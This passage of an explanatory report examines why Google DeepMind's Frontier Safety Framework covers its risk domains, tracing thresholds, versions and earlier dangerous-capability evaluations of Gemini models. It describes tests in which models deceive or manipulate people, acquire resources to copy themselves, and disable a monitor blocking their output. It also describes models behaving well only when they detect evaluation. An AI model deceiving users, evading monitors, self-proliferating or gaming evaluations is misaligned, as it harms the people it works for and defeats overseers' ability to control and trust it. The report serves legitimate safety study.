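# Why Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers the risks it does

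## What the Framework is and how it sets its thresholds

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of protocols through which Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tries to detect and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. Google published the first version on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times. The Framework names a few risk domains, such as cyber attack, and sets one or more capability thresholds in each, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google tests new models against these thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company must judge that its safeguards are strong enough before it releases the model.

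Other developers have similar documents. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, Google DeepMind was the third frontier company to adopt one.

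The table shows how the list of domains has changed. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and R&D for research and development.

| Version | Date | Risk domains | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning R&D | 7 |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | CBRN; cyber; machine learning R&D; deceptive alignment (exploratory) | 7, including 2 for deceptive alignment |
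| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D; misalignment (exploratory, and outside Google's formal list of domains) | 7, including 2 for misalignment that Google called illustrative |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D and misalignment (one merged domain) | 5, plus 2 in a new lower tier |

Version 3.1 is the newest on Google DeepMind's own list, and there is no sign of a later one as of early October 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), a trade press article from 23 September, describes changes that match version 3.1. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October for the company's latest model, also uses both tiers of threshold, but it puts machine learning R&D under the heading "Loss of Control", which version 3.1 does not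 use.

The Framework covers only Google's own models. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a frontier model partly as one whose reasoning and ability to act as an agent come near or exceed those of Google's other models. Google also judges its own compliance. Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) named the internal bodies that would approve a response to a worrying test result, including a Responsibility and Safety Council. Version 3.1 refers to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. frontierrisk considers version 3.1 an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is harsher, saying that the frameworks of five companies, including Google DeepMind, have "weak teeth" and that some lack independent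 audits or clear decision authority. The same index links the latest round of updates to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so research is probably no longer the only influence on these documents.

Google presents the Framework as one part of its safety work. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) places it alongside alignment research, which trains models to act in accordance with human values, and the company's general responsibility practices, all under Google's AI Principles. Those other practices deal with many risks that the Framework leaves out, so a risk's absence from the Framework doesn't mean that Google ignores it. For example, Google DeepMind was already testing its models for chemical, radiological and nuclear capabilities in May 2024, according to version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, although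 none of the three was yet a domain. For each risk it covers, the Framework adds a defined threshold, tests aimed at that threshold, and a required review before release.

### How Google derives a threshold

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of capability at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Mitigations are safeguards such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, and protecting it from theft. Google first assesses what a model can do without safeguards and then assesses the safeguards, so a model at a CCL may still be safe to release.

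Google has described its method in nearly the same words since 2024. It starts with a high-risk domain and works out the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm there. This work is usually called threat modelling. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes it as identifying, analysing and quantifying possible threats, usually with experts in the field. Google then defines the CCL as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause harm along those paths.

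One of the biosecurity thresholds in version 1.0 illustrates these steps. Google began with a malicious amateur who cannot mount a biological attack because he doesn't know which agents would do great harm, or how to acquire and use them. A model could close that gap by suggesting plausible attack strategies or giving detailed instructions. Google therefore set the CCL at the point where a model can significantly help a non-expert develop a *known* biological threat. A model can reach this CCL without being able to invent anything, because this path to an attack doesn't require invention. Google set a separate threshold for models that help experts develop novel threats.

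Because CCLs are defined as minimal, they are useful mainly for ruling danger out. If every main path to a harm requires a certain capability, a model without it can't contribute much to that harm, and under version 3.1 Google deems such a model an acceptable risk. CCLs are less useful for showing that a model is dangerous, because a model may have the capability and never cause harm. Google acknowledged this in version 2.0, calling its CCLs conservative and saying it was unclear how far they would translate into harm in the real world.

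Even ruling out a risk depends on having found the right paths. Since version 2.0, Google has referred to the "main foreseeable paths", which leaves room for paths that nobody foresaw. A bigger gap is that the derivation takes the domain as given. Tracing paths within biosecurity and cyber attack can't show that a third domain belongs on the list. A danger outside the listed domains has no CCL, so a model could pass every test under the Framework and still pose that danger. Google says it keeps looking for further domains, but that search is separate from the derivation, and Google has explained it in much less detail.

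Some thresholds also fit the definition loosely. In version 3.1 a model reaches the lower of the two machine learning R&D thresholds when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" so that progress speeds up substantially. That describes what people have done with a model, which isn't quite a capability. (Google has a practical reason for it. The company expects no outsider to put much more effort into AI research than it does itself, so its own rate of progress is good evidence.)

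The thresholds also no longer include numbers. In version 1.0, Google gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. In version 2.0, the example was a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, and one cyber threshold required a cut in attackers' costs of "an order of magnitude or more". With version 3.0, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) moved to phrases such as "additional expected harm at severe scale", and version 3.1's glossary has no entry for severe harm. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the version 3.0 definitions had been sharpened to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. The new definitions may well do that better, but they are harder for an outsider to check. The Future of Life Institute's criticism that company frameworks sometimes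 lack quantitative thresholds applies to Google's.

### Tests, uplift and security levels

Safeguards take time to build, so Google wants notice before a model reaches a CCL. It uses **early warning evaluations**, which test for dangerous capabilities to show how near a model is to a threshold. The evaluators try to give the model tools and extra computing power, because without them it may look weaker than the systems people later build from it with these additions.

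An **alert threshold** is a result that Google sets somewhat below the CCL. Version 1.0 had an explicit rule for the size of the gap, based on how often Google aimed to test its models. Google aimed to test them at every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a single measure that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It would design the tests so that a model reached the alert threshold while still more than one such interval from the CCL. A model below the threshold would therefore be tested again before it could reach the CCL. In version 3.1, Google instead assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It assesses later versions if they have gained enough capability to undermine the earlier judgment. The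 alert threshold may now draw on expert opinion as well as test scores.

A model that crosses an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the CCL. Google examines it more closely and draws up a response plan, which may include moving the alert threshold if the company decides that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. In 2024 this process was preparation for later models, as Dragan and colleagues wrote that the risks were beyond the reach of models at the time. Their statement now seems out of date, since the blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's safety summary for its October 2026 model "cannot rule out various thresholds".

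**Uplift** is the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, and measuring it requires a baseline. Suppose a cyber attack costs $1 million without AI, $500,000 with the AI tools of 2024 and $80,000 with a new model (the figures are invented). The new model cuts the cost by a factor of 12.5 compared with no AI, but only 6.25 compared with 2024 tools, which would fall short of the tenfold cut in version 2.0. Google did use 2024 technology as the baseline for that threshold, while for CBRN it compared the model with no generative AI. Since version 3.0, the baseline for every misuse threshold has been a world without generative AI. A rival's equally capable model therefore can't keep a Google model below a CCL, but Google does consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether its own safeguards are adequate.

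**Security levels** grade the protection of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model without them. In version 1.0 Google used its own scale from 0 to 4. It has since followed a scale from RAND, a US research institute, adopting RAND's goals for each level but not its specific measures. In version 3.1 Google recommends "level 2+" for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs, which is RAND's level 2 with extra defences against insiders and well-resourced groups that are not states. For machine learning R&D, Google recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for models that could fully replace its teams of AI researchers.

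These are recommendations to the whole field, and Google argues that they do little good unless every developer follows them. In version 2.0, it also warned that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under version 3.1, Google may also accept weaker security than recommended if it matches what other developers apply to comparable models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

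### Three questions that the documents run together

Google's tables mix its reasons for including a domain in the Framework, setting the domain's threshold where it did, and recommending a given level of security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of risks and the definition of thresholds as separate practices. Version 1.0 of Google's Framework gave the reasons for both in a single column headed "Rationale". From version 2.0, the column is headed "Recommended security level and rationale", and in most of it Google compares the damage from stolen model weights with the drawbacks of protecting them.

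A reader could mistake Google's arguments about security for its reasons for including a domain. In the harmful manipulation entry in version 3.1, Google writes that the harm would unfold relatively slowly and that society has workable defences against it. These points count against costly protection of the weights, but they are closer to reasons for leaving the domain out than for including it. In the same column of the CBRN entry, Google argues for protecting the weights because defences against certain CBRN threats are difficult to build. That difficulty would also be a reason to include the domain, but Google doesn't offer it as one.

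Google's reasoning about thresholds and security is indirect evidence of why each domain is in the Framework, because a company can't decide how well to guard a model without some view of what a thief would do with it. The reasoning can show which harms Google had in mind once a domain was included, but not what Google compared that domain with or why it left other candidates out.

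## The research on dangerous capabilities that came before the Framework, 2023 to March 2024

Google DeepMind had been studying dangerous capabilities for at least a year when it published its first list of domains, and that research is probably the best guide to where the list came from. The two most important papers are *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which set out the capabilities that developers should test for, and *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Mary Phuong and other Google DeepMind researchers, March 2024), which reported tests of several of these capabilities in Google's own models. Two months after the second paper, Dragan and colleagues introduced the Framework as building on this research.

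Ten of the 2023 paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind and the others at OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, so the paper was not a statement of Google's policy. But two of the authors, Sebastian Farquhar and Lewis Ho, later helped develop the Framework, and a third, Allan Dafoe, helped lead that work.

### Extreme risks and the nine capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues define extreme risks as those that would be extremely large in scale, "even relative to the scale of deployment". (Harm that is large only because millions of people use a product presumably doesn't count.) One of their two measures of scale is direct damage, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental losses. The other is disruption of the social and political order, such as war between states, a significant erosion in the quality of public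 discourse, or the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. This 2023 definition was broad enough to include manipulation from the start. Version 3.1 of the Framework has no comparable definition.

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities. The last column of the table shows which of them Google tested in Gemini 1.0, the first generation of its Gemini models.

| Capability | What a model with it could do | Google's tests of Gemini 1.0 |
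|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, avoid detection once inside, or plant subtle bugs while working as a coding assistant | Hacking exercises |
| Deception | Tell believable lies, predict their effect and keep track of what to conceal; impersonate a human | Conversations with people |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shape people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods, and convince them to do things they otherwise wouldn't | Conversations with people |
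| Political strategy | Do the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence | None reported |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons, or help to build or invent new ones | Questions about CBRN hazards |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many interdependent steps and adapt them to obstacles, even in unfamiliar settings | Only as part of other tests |
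| AI development | Build new AI systems, or greatly speed up the people who build them | Some machine learning tasks |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under evaluation or in use, and know facts about itself and its surroundings | Tasks that require reasoning about its own setup |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money, rent computers and run many other AI systems on them | Agent tasks |

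"Model evaluation for extreme risks" gives only brief reasons for choosing these nine capabilities. Most are offensive capabilities, useful for exerting influence or threatening security. Some, such as situational awareness, would help a misaligned model evade human oversight. The paper leaves out generally useful skills like browsing the internet and understanding text, although these could contribute to both kinds of danger. It calls the list non-exhaustive, and it doesn't rank the entries or estimate how likely each is to lead to a disaster. As evidence of widespread concern, it cites a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That result supports taking extreme risks seriously, but it isn't evidence about which capabilities would produce them.

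The paper's scope depended partly on what a test can detect. Shevlane and colleagues limited it to misuse and misalignment because these required a new generation of tests. They excluded two other kinds of risk that they considered important. Structural risks depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, so tests of a model reveal less about them. Harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently was already covered by existing tests of accuracy and robustness. Google drew a similar boundary in version 1.0 of the Framework, which covers risks "at the model level". The limits of model testing are a likely reason the Framework has no domain for, say, economic upheaval, although Google hasn't said so.

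Within that scope, Shevlane and colleagues recommended that tests cover as many plausible threat models as possible. They warned that nobody could anticipate every path to extreme harm, particularly with highly capable models that might find creative strategies. They also thought that the worst scenarios would combine several dangerous capabilities, some of which a user, a hired worker or another AI system could supply. A list of separate domains, each with its own threshold, doesn't account well for such combinations. Version 1.0 partly addresses this by noting that an assessment in any of its domains involves cross-cutting capabilities such as agency and tool use.

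### What a model can do and what it is inclined to do

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish a model's capability to cause extreme harm, which dangerous capability tests measure, from its propensity to do so, which alignment evaluations measure. A model might be able to write a destructive computer virus but never do so unless asked. Alignment evaluations check whether a model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down, or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against human interests. They also check whether it resists malicious users who try to access its dangerous capabilities.

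"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes a simple rule for combining evaluations of dangerous capabilities and alignment. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is misaligned. Before deploying such a model, the developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. Google applies its thresholds in the same order, assessing capability before safeguards.

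Propensity is harder to test than capability, which is one reason to begin with capability. Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the most difficult kind to build, because a model must behave well across a wide range of situations and testers can try only some of them. For example, a model's answer that it doesn't object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown. A model might also behave well only because it detects that it is being evaluated.

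The rule works better for misuse than for misalignment. It is realistic to assume misuse, because somebody will probably try to misuse any widely available model. But developers usually don't know whether a model is misaligned, and a developer who always assumes that it is will treat every sufficiently capable model as a threat. This difference may help explain why version 1.0 covered misuse but left misaligned AI to future work, which Google wrote might require new evaluations and control measures.

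### From the list to tests of Gemini

When the 2023 paper appeared, researchers had begun to test only a few of the nine capabilities. ARC Evals, since renamed METR, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation. OpenAI and its outside testers had examined GPT-4's skill at cyber operations and its ability to buy certain chemical compounds. Google DeepMind was working on manipulation, where Phuong led the "Make-me-say" project, a game in which a model tries to lead an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word.

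Google presented such tests as an extension of ordinary practice. In a post for the company, *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, Shevlane (2023) pointed out that developers already checked models for misleading statements, biased decisions and copied text. Version 1.0 of the Framework links to this post and uses the term "early warning evaluations", which echoes the post's title. Shevlane also told Fortune, in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023), that any safety standard for deployment would need tools for finding out what a system can do and where it goes wrong.

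By the end of 2023, Google had tested its own models in five areas: offensive cybersecurity, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation, situational awareness, and CBRN. Google summarised the tests in its technical report *Gemini* (2023) and promised more detail in an upcoming paper. The March 2024 paper covered four groups of tests, replacing situational awareness with "self-reasoning" and leaving out CBRN.

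Google's reasons for picking these areas are clearer from a talk Phuong gave in July 2024 than from the results. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) listed early signs that AI could pose severe risks. OpenAI had found that experts rated plans for a biological attack slightly higher when the planners had access to a language model. Another research group had built language-model agents that hacked websites on their own and exploited real vulnerabilities, including previously unknown ones. She considered it more speculative, but quite plausible, that AI would help fringe groups recruit members or help states interfere in elections. For self-proliferation, she pointed to METR's work on an AI that earns money, copies itself and improves without human oversight.

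Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. The cyber work showed models doing something dangerous, while the case for self-proliferation rested on a hypothetical scenario. Phuong called self-proliferation "perhaps one of the less likely threat models", so high likelihood can't have been the reason for testing it. METR's earlier work and the severity of the scenario are both plausible reasons.

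Governments had some influence as well. Google also had outside groups test Gemini Ultra for autonomous replication, CBRN risks, cyber capabilities and societal risks. It chose the groups for their expertise in areas that included those named in the White House's voluntary commitments, the US executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by governments on AI safety. By the time Google wrote the Framework, AI developers and governments already agreed on much of its list of risks.

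### The four groups of tests

Google tested **persuasion and deception** by having people talk one to one with a model in four kinds of test. In Charm Offensive, the model tries to build rapport and trust, and the participant rates it afterwards. In Hidden Agenda, the model tries to steer a person towards an action while concealing its purpose. Web of Lies measures whether the model can change what someone believes, both when it tells the truth and when it lies. In the fourth test, the model openly tries to persuade a person to act against their own interest, for instance by giving away money.

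Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra deceived or influenced participants in some cases, but *Gemini* describes the overall results as mixed. Google later ran the same kinds of test on Gemma 2, a family of smaller open-weight models, and *Gemma 2* (2024) reports the results in more detail. The largest Gemma 2 model scored between 60% and 87% on seven measures of rapport, from a sample of 100 people, and did better than the Gemini 1.0 models. It was much less successful at changing beliefs through lies. In Web of Lies it scored 18% when telling the truth and 1% when lying, each with a margin of error of four or five points, and earlier models had shown the same pattern. In the donation test, neither Gemma 2 nor the Gemini models differed significantly from a baseline in which researchers asked people how much they would like to give.

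The models of that period were likeable, but this did not reliably give them harmful influence. The tests may understate what a model could do over weeks of contact, because they used short conversations with strangers. They may also overstate a model's influence, because study participants have less at stake than in ordinary life and may go along with requests more easily.

The **cybersecurity** tests relied mainly on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system, usually for entertainment or training. Google gave the models access to a command line and had them work alone on three sets of challenges that differed in realism, difficulty and the hacking skills they required. Gemini Ultra solved various entry-level challenges, but every model struggled when a challenge required longer exploration and planning. Google also tested whether the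 models could recognise security fixes and vulnerabilities in source code, and their accuracy was notably low. According to Phuong, the three sets contained many easy challenges at different levels of realism and some slightly harder ones, but none difficult enough to be comparable to the danger that Google was concerned about. Low scores were therefore good evidence that a model was unlikely to be able to disrupt a power grid, for example, but high scores would have been weaker evidence that it could.

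**Self-proliferation** is a model's ability to keep itself running by acquiring resources. Google split it into smaller skills and tested each by giving tasks to an agent, a model that can take actions such as searching the web through a text-based browser. Some tasks involved setting up basic infrastructure, such as an email account or a Bitcoin address. Others involved raising money, for example by building a product that people would pay for or editing a podcast so that a celebrity seemed to ask for donations on the agent's behalf. A third kind tested whether the agent could improve AI systems, by doing simple training runs or implementing a research paper from scratch. Agents based on Gemini Pro and Ultra weren't close to succeeding on most of the difficult tasks.

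The **self-reasoning** tests were meant to show when a model becomes aware of the guardrails around it. The agent receives an ordinary task that it can complete only by noticing something about its own setup and changing it. In Phuong's example, a monitor blocks part of the required output, and the agent has to discover this and disable the monitor. Gemini Pro and Ultra generally failed to notice such opportunities without hints. These tests measure capability in Shevlane and colleagues' sense. If an agent disables a monitor to complete its task, that shows it can do so, but not whether it would do so for its own purposes.

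Later models have far surpassed these scores. In Google's machine learning tests for *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the best attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the best expert-written solutions in two cases. Scores were already rising in 2024. Phuong said that they had risen by about 20% on most tests, and by 10% on some persuasion measures, from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a gap of three months at most. Her team then spent a few weeks trying to get better performance from the models and gained roughly another 30%. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that models can have abilities nobody has yet found. They cited GPT-3, whose performance researchers improved significantly with a new way of prompting many months after its release. The 30% gain suggests that the early Gemini scores were also lower than the models' real ability.

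### How far was Gemini from implementing a paper?

A test that every model fails gives little warning, because a model that is almost capable gets the same score as one that is far from it. The March 2024 paper offered ways to measure how close a model came to succeeding, and its task "Implement paper" illustrates one of them. The task belongs to the self-proliferation group, presumably because a model that can reproduce machine learning research might use that skill to improve itself.

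The researchers divided the task into four milestones that the agent had to pass in order. An agent that always fails at the first milestone never reaches the others, so they prepared a separate starting point for each milestone and ran the agent ten times from each. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a later reanalysis (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), reports that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all forty unguided runs, ten at each milestone.

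To finish the whole task, an agent must pass every milestone. If its chances at the four are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄, and these are independent, its chance of finishing is

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

The researchers didn't know these chances, so for each milestone they first treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated on the results. After ten failures in ten runs, this gives an average estimate of one in twelve for a milestone. Multiplying four such estimates gives about one in 20,700 for the task. The researchers reported a more cautious figure of less than one in 2,700, the upper end of a 97.5% credible interval. On their assumptions, there was a 97.5% probability that the true chance was below this bound.

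That number is small mostly because of the multiplication. If the researchers had instead run the whole task forty times and every run had failed, the same kind of calculation would have given an upper bound of about 9%. Dividing the task into milestones gave a bound more than two hundred times lower from the same number of failed runs.

This gain depends on the milestones being independent, and they may not be. Suppose one hidden factor, such as whether the agent can use its programming tools properly, decides the outcome at all four. If the chance that this factor is favourable is one in twelve, the chance of finishing the task is also one in twelve, and multiplying the four milestone probabilities would greatly underestimate it. The prepared starting points may also differ from the situations an agent would reach by itself. In 2024, Højmark and colleagues, whom Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues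 cite, found that milestone methods can underestimate the chance of success.

The figure also applies to a single complete trial, whereas a determined user could try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make while its total chance of success stayed below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit is 166 complete trials if the agent has to start again after every failure, but only ten attempts at individual milestones if it can keep the milestones it has already passed. The March 2024 paper made no claim about repeated attempts, so this doesn't refute it. But the smaller number seems more relevant to a risk like self-proliferation, in which an agent could save its work and continue.

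The researchers also used human help to measure how far the agent was from succeeding. A person could choose the best of several actions that the agent proposed. If that failed, the person could demonstrate the solution, and the researchers measured how probable the agent had considered each demonstrated step. They expressed all this help in bits, the standard unit of information. Choosing one of eight proposals supplies at most three bits, because eight is two cubed. Demonstrating a step that the agent had given a one-in-a-thousand probability supplies about ten. The total for a task measures how much help the agent still needs. Phuong hoped that this total would change fairly smoothly from one model to the next, so that her team could plot it over time and predict when the agent would succeed alone.

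That hope depends on gradual progress. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can't reliably predict the capabilities of future models. A dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the simpler abilities meant to warn of it, or after them but before the next round of tests. Sudden progress matters less for misuse, because a thorough test of the finished model can still catch the new ability before release. For misalignment, waiting for the finished model may be too late.

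### What the forecasters expected

In late 2023 Google DeepMind also asked a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, to estimate when frontier models would reach certain critical levels of dangerous capability. In her talk, Phuong said the forecasters generally agreed that this would happen soon, with dates of 2025 or 2027 for some of the levels.

The timeline for version 1.0 of the Framework looks a little relaxed beside these dates. Google aimed to have the Framework in operation by early 2025, which it expected to be "well before these risks materialize". If the forecasters were right about the earliest levels, Google might have had less than a year to spare.

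The early predicted dates were close for Google's models but probably somewhat too soon. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any CCL by June 2025, but had improved so much at cyber tasks that Google began a response plan, with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. By October 2026, Google could no longer rule out several thresholds for its newest model. The later date, 2027, is still ahead.

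This comparison is rough. The forecasts were about frontier models in general, and another company's model could reach a level before Google's did. Google has also changed several thresholds since. The forecasters may not even have been considering the thresholds that Google published in May 2024, because version 1.0 lists forecasting the arrival of the CCLs as future work. The forecasts were right about the general timescale, and they were made when Gemini was failing most of the difficult tasks.

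Forecasters can also underestimate cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a separate set of predictions and found that the median forecast for Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, was 20 percentage points too low. The author suggests that some forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because these would invite scrutiny.

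### Why the scores could not choose the domains

The March 2024 paper gave good support to the claims that researchers can measure these capabilities, at least crudely, and that Google's models in early 2024 were still some way from using them to cause severe harm. Both claims were useful to a company designing a system of thresholds and early warnings, because a threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model is approaching it.

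Test scores could not show whether these were the most likely sources of severe harm. A score measures a model's capability, but the probability of a disaster also depends on who would want to cause it, what else they would need and how well society could defend itself. Phuong acknowledged that the link between her team's tests and the threat models was still "very rough". Identifying the most likely dangers would also require comparing them with others, some of which had no tests. Political strategy was on the 2023 list, but Google reported no test for it, so its absence from later work can't be the result of a low score.

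Phuong explained Google's choice more directly. She described the Framework's seven thresholds as representing threat models that Google considered "particularly likely and particularly tractable to address". Tractability is a sensible reason to work on one problem before another, but it doesn't show how dangerous a problem is. Google could therefore have left out a severe risk because it didn't yet know how to test for it or guard against it.

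Google may also have kept some of the evidence behind the choice private for good reason. Shevlane and colleagues warned that publishing test results, datasets and methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could help attackers or encourage new weapons programmes. That warning would apply most strongly to biology, where outsiders would most like to know how Google compared the possible routes to an attack.

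The published results did not determine which four domains the Framework first covered. It included autonomy even though the early Gemini models had failed at most of the self-proliferation tasks. It did not include persuasion, at which the same models had some success with real people.

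## The first four domains in May 2024 and the reason given for each

Version 1.0 of the Framework set seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in four domains. Google gave a rationale of one to three sentences for each CCL, and these rationales were the fullest explanation it gave at the time for covering those domains.

| Domain | Threshold | What a model at the threshold can do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware |
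| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, beyond what other means allow |
| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Significantly help someone with a PhD or more develop novel biological threats that could cause a very serious incident |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security |
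| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure |
| Machine learning R&D | Level 1 | Significantly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Machine learning R&D | Level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

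Inclusion on this list had modest consequences in May 2024, because Google had not yet decided which safeguards each threshold would require. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, noted that the text often uses "aim" and never "commit". Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, accepted this and replied that the science was still early and that best practices would have to evolve. This looseness makes Google's motives easier to identify in the first version than in later ones, because the first version's rationales deal only with the harm itself.

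### Autonomy

Google's argument for the autonomy threshold has three premises:

- A model that can act flexibly in many fields could do harm by many means, which makes the harm difficult to predict.
- A model that works alone and acquires its own resources could expand its activity a great deal before running short of anything.
- If well-equipped bad actors supported it, this activity might be especially hard to contain.

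The second premise matters most. Suppose that a copy of the model costs $10 a day to run and earns $12 (the figures are invented). After five days, its surplus pays for the first day of a second copy, which then pays for itself. If each copy earned only $9, the copies could not keep running unless someone subsidised them. Google put the threshold at the point where a model can *sustain* its copies, which is roughly where the premise becomes true. Growth could still stall, for instance if the copies competed for the same work or the companies renting out the computers closed their accounts.

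The rationales for biosecurity and cybersecurity each describe a kind of attack, but the one for autonomy describes no particular weapon, victim or target. Autonomy is a way of making many harms larger, which doesn't quite fit a method that starts from the main paths to harm.

The misuse framing is awkward too. Google defined autonomy in a footnote as the potential *misuse* of models that can act over long periods and in many fields. But a well-funded criminal can rent computers, so a model's ability to support itself matters most when its users are poor or when nobody is directing it. A self-sustaining model that nobody directs looks more like a loss of control than misuse. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a June 2024 review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), similarly objects that Google made autonomy a domain while presuming that the models themselves posed no threat of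 this kind. Mowshowitz agreed that they probably wouldn't for a while, but he was less confident than Google and wanted the autonomy tests to include a check for misalignment. Google dropped the domain in the next version.

### Biosecurity and cybersecurity

The argument about amateur biological attacks depends on the assumption that amateurs are stopped by a lack of knowledge, which a model could supply. The threshold is defined by comparing the model's help with "other means", so a model that only repeats what an amateur could easily find elsewhere shouldn't meet it.

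If amateurs also lack laboratory skill, equipment or materials, better knowledge will raise the risk by less than the rationale suggests. Google's tests at the time couldn't settle whether they do. *Gemini* reports that experts read the first Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial biology questions and judged, among other things, how accurate each answer was and how far a non-expert could act on it. Such a test can show whether a model supplies the missing knowledge, but not whether someone with that knowledge would succeed in a laboratory.

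Unlike the amateur threshold, which concerns how many people could mount an attack, the expert threshold concerns how bad the worst attack could be. Experts already know about existing agents, but very few of those agents could do exceptional harm. A model that helped experts enhance these agents, or discover others as harmful, would make a very severe attack or accident more likely. A model might reach either threshold without the other, since explaining established biology clearly and contributing to new biology are separate skills.

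Google conceded that people with limited expertise can already carry out cyber attacks on weakly defended organisations. The added danger is that automation would make these attacks cheaper and more numerous. If each attack takes a person one working day, that person can attack about 250 organisations a year, while an automated attacker is limited mainly by computing power. The harm would depend on how many such organisations exist and what they are responsible for, and Google gave no estimate. This threshold looks like the mildest of the seven. Mowshowitz placed it between the "medium" and "high" levels in OpenAI's equivalent document, but called autonomy level 1 and cyber enablement level 1 "five alarm" fires, the latter if the model got into the wrong hands.

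The other cyber threshold covers severe attacks on important targets. These require expertise and effort along the whole "kill chain", the series of steps from studying a target to doing the damage. Google expected models to get better at writing text, programming and using tools, and people to learn more about how to apply them to hacking. Together, these changes could get amateurs past the difficult steps. The argument holds only if models help with every difficult step, because an amateur who gets help with four out of five still fails at the fifth. The rationale also leaves out defenders, who could use the same programming ability to find and repair weaknesses first. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is probably the biggest uncertainty in this domain.

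Stein-Perlman thought that six of the seven thresholds described capabilities that would be a very big deal even in ordinary terms. High thresholds narrow what a domain covers. One commenter on his post doubted that the protections of the time would contain a model slightly below the biosecurity thresholds, and version 1.0 had no lower tier for such a model. Google added one in April 2026.

### Machine learning research as a multiplier

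Faster AI research doesn't injure anyone by itself, so Google had to explain what would follow from it.

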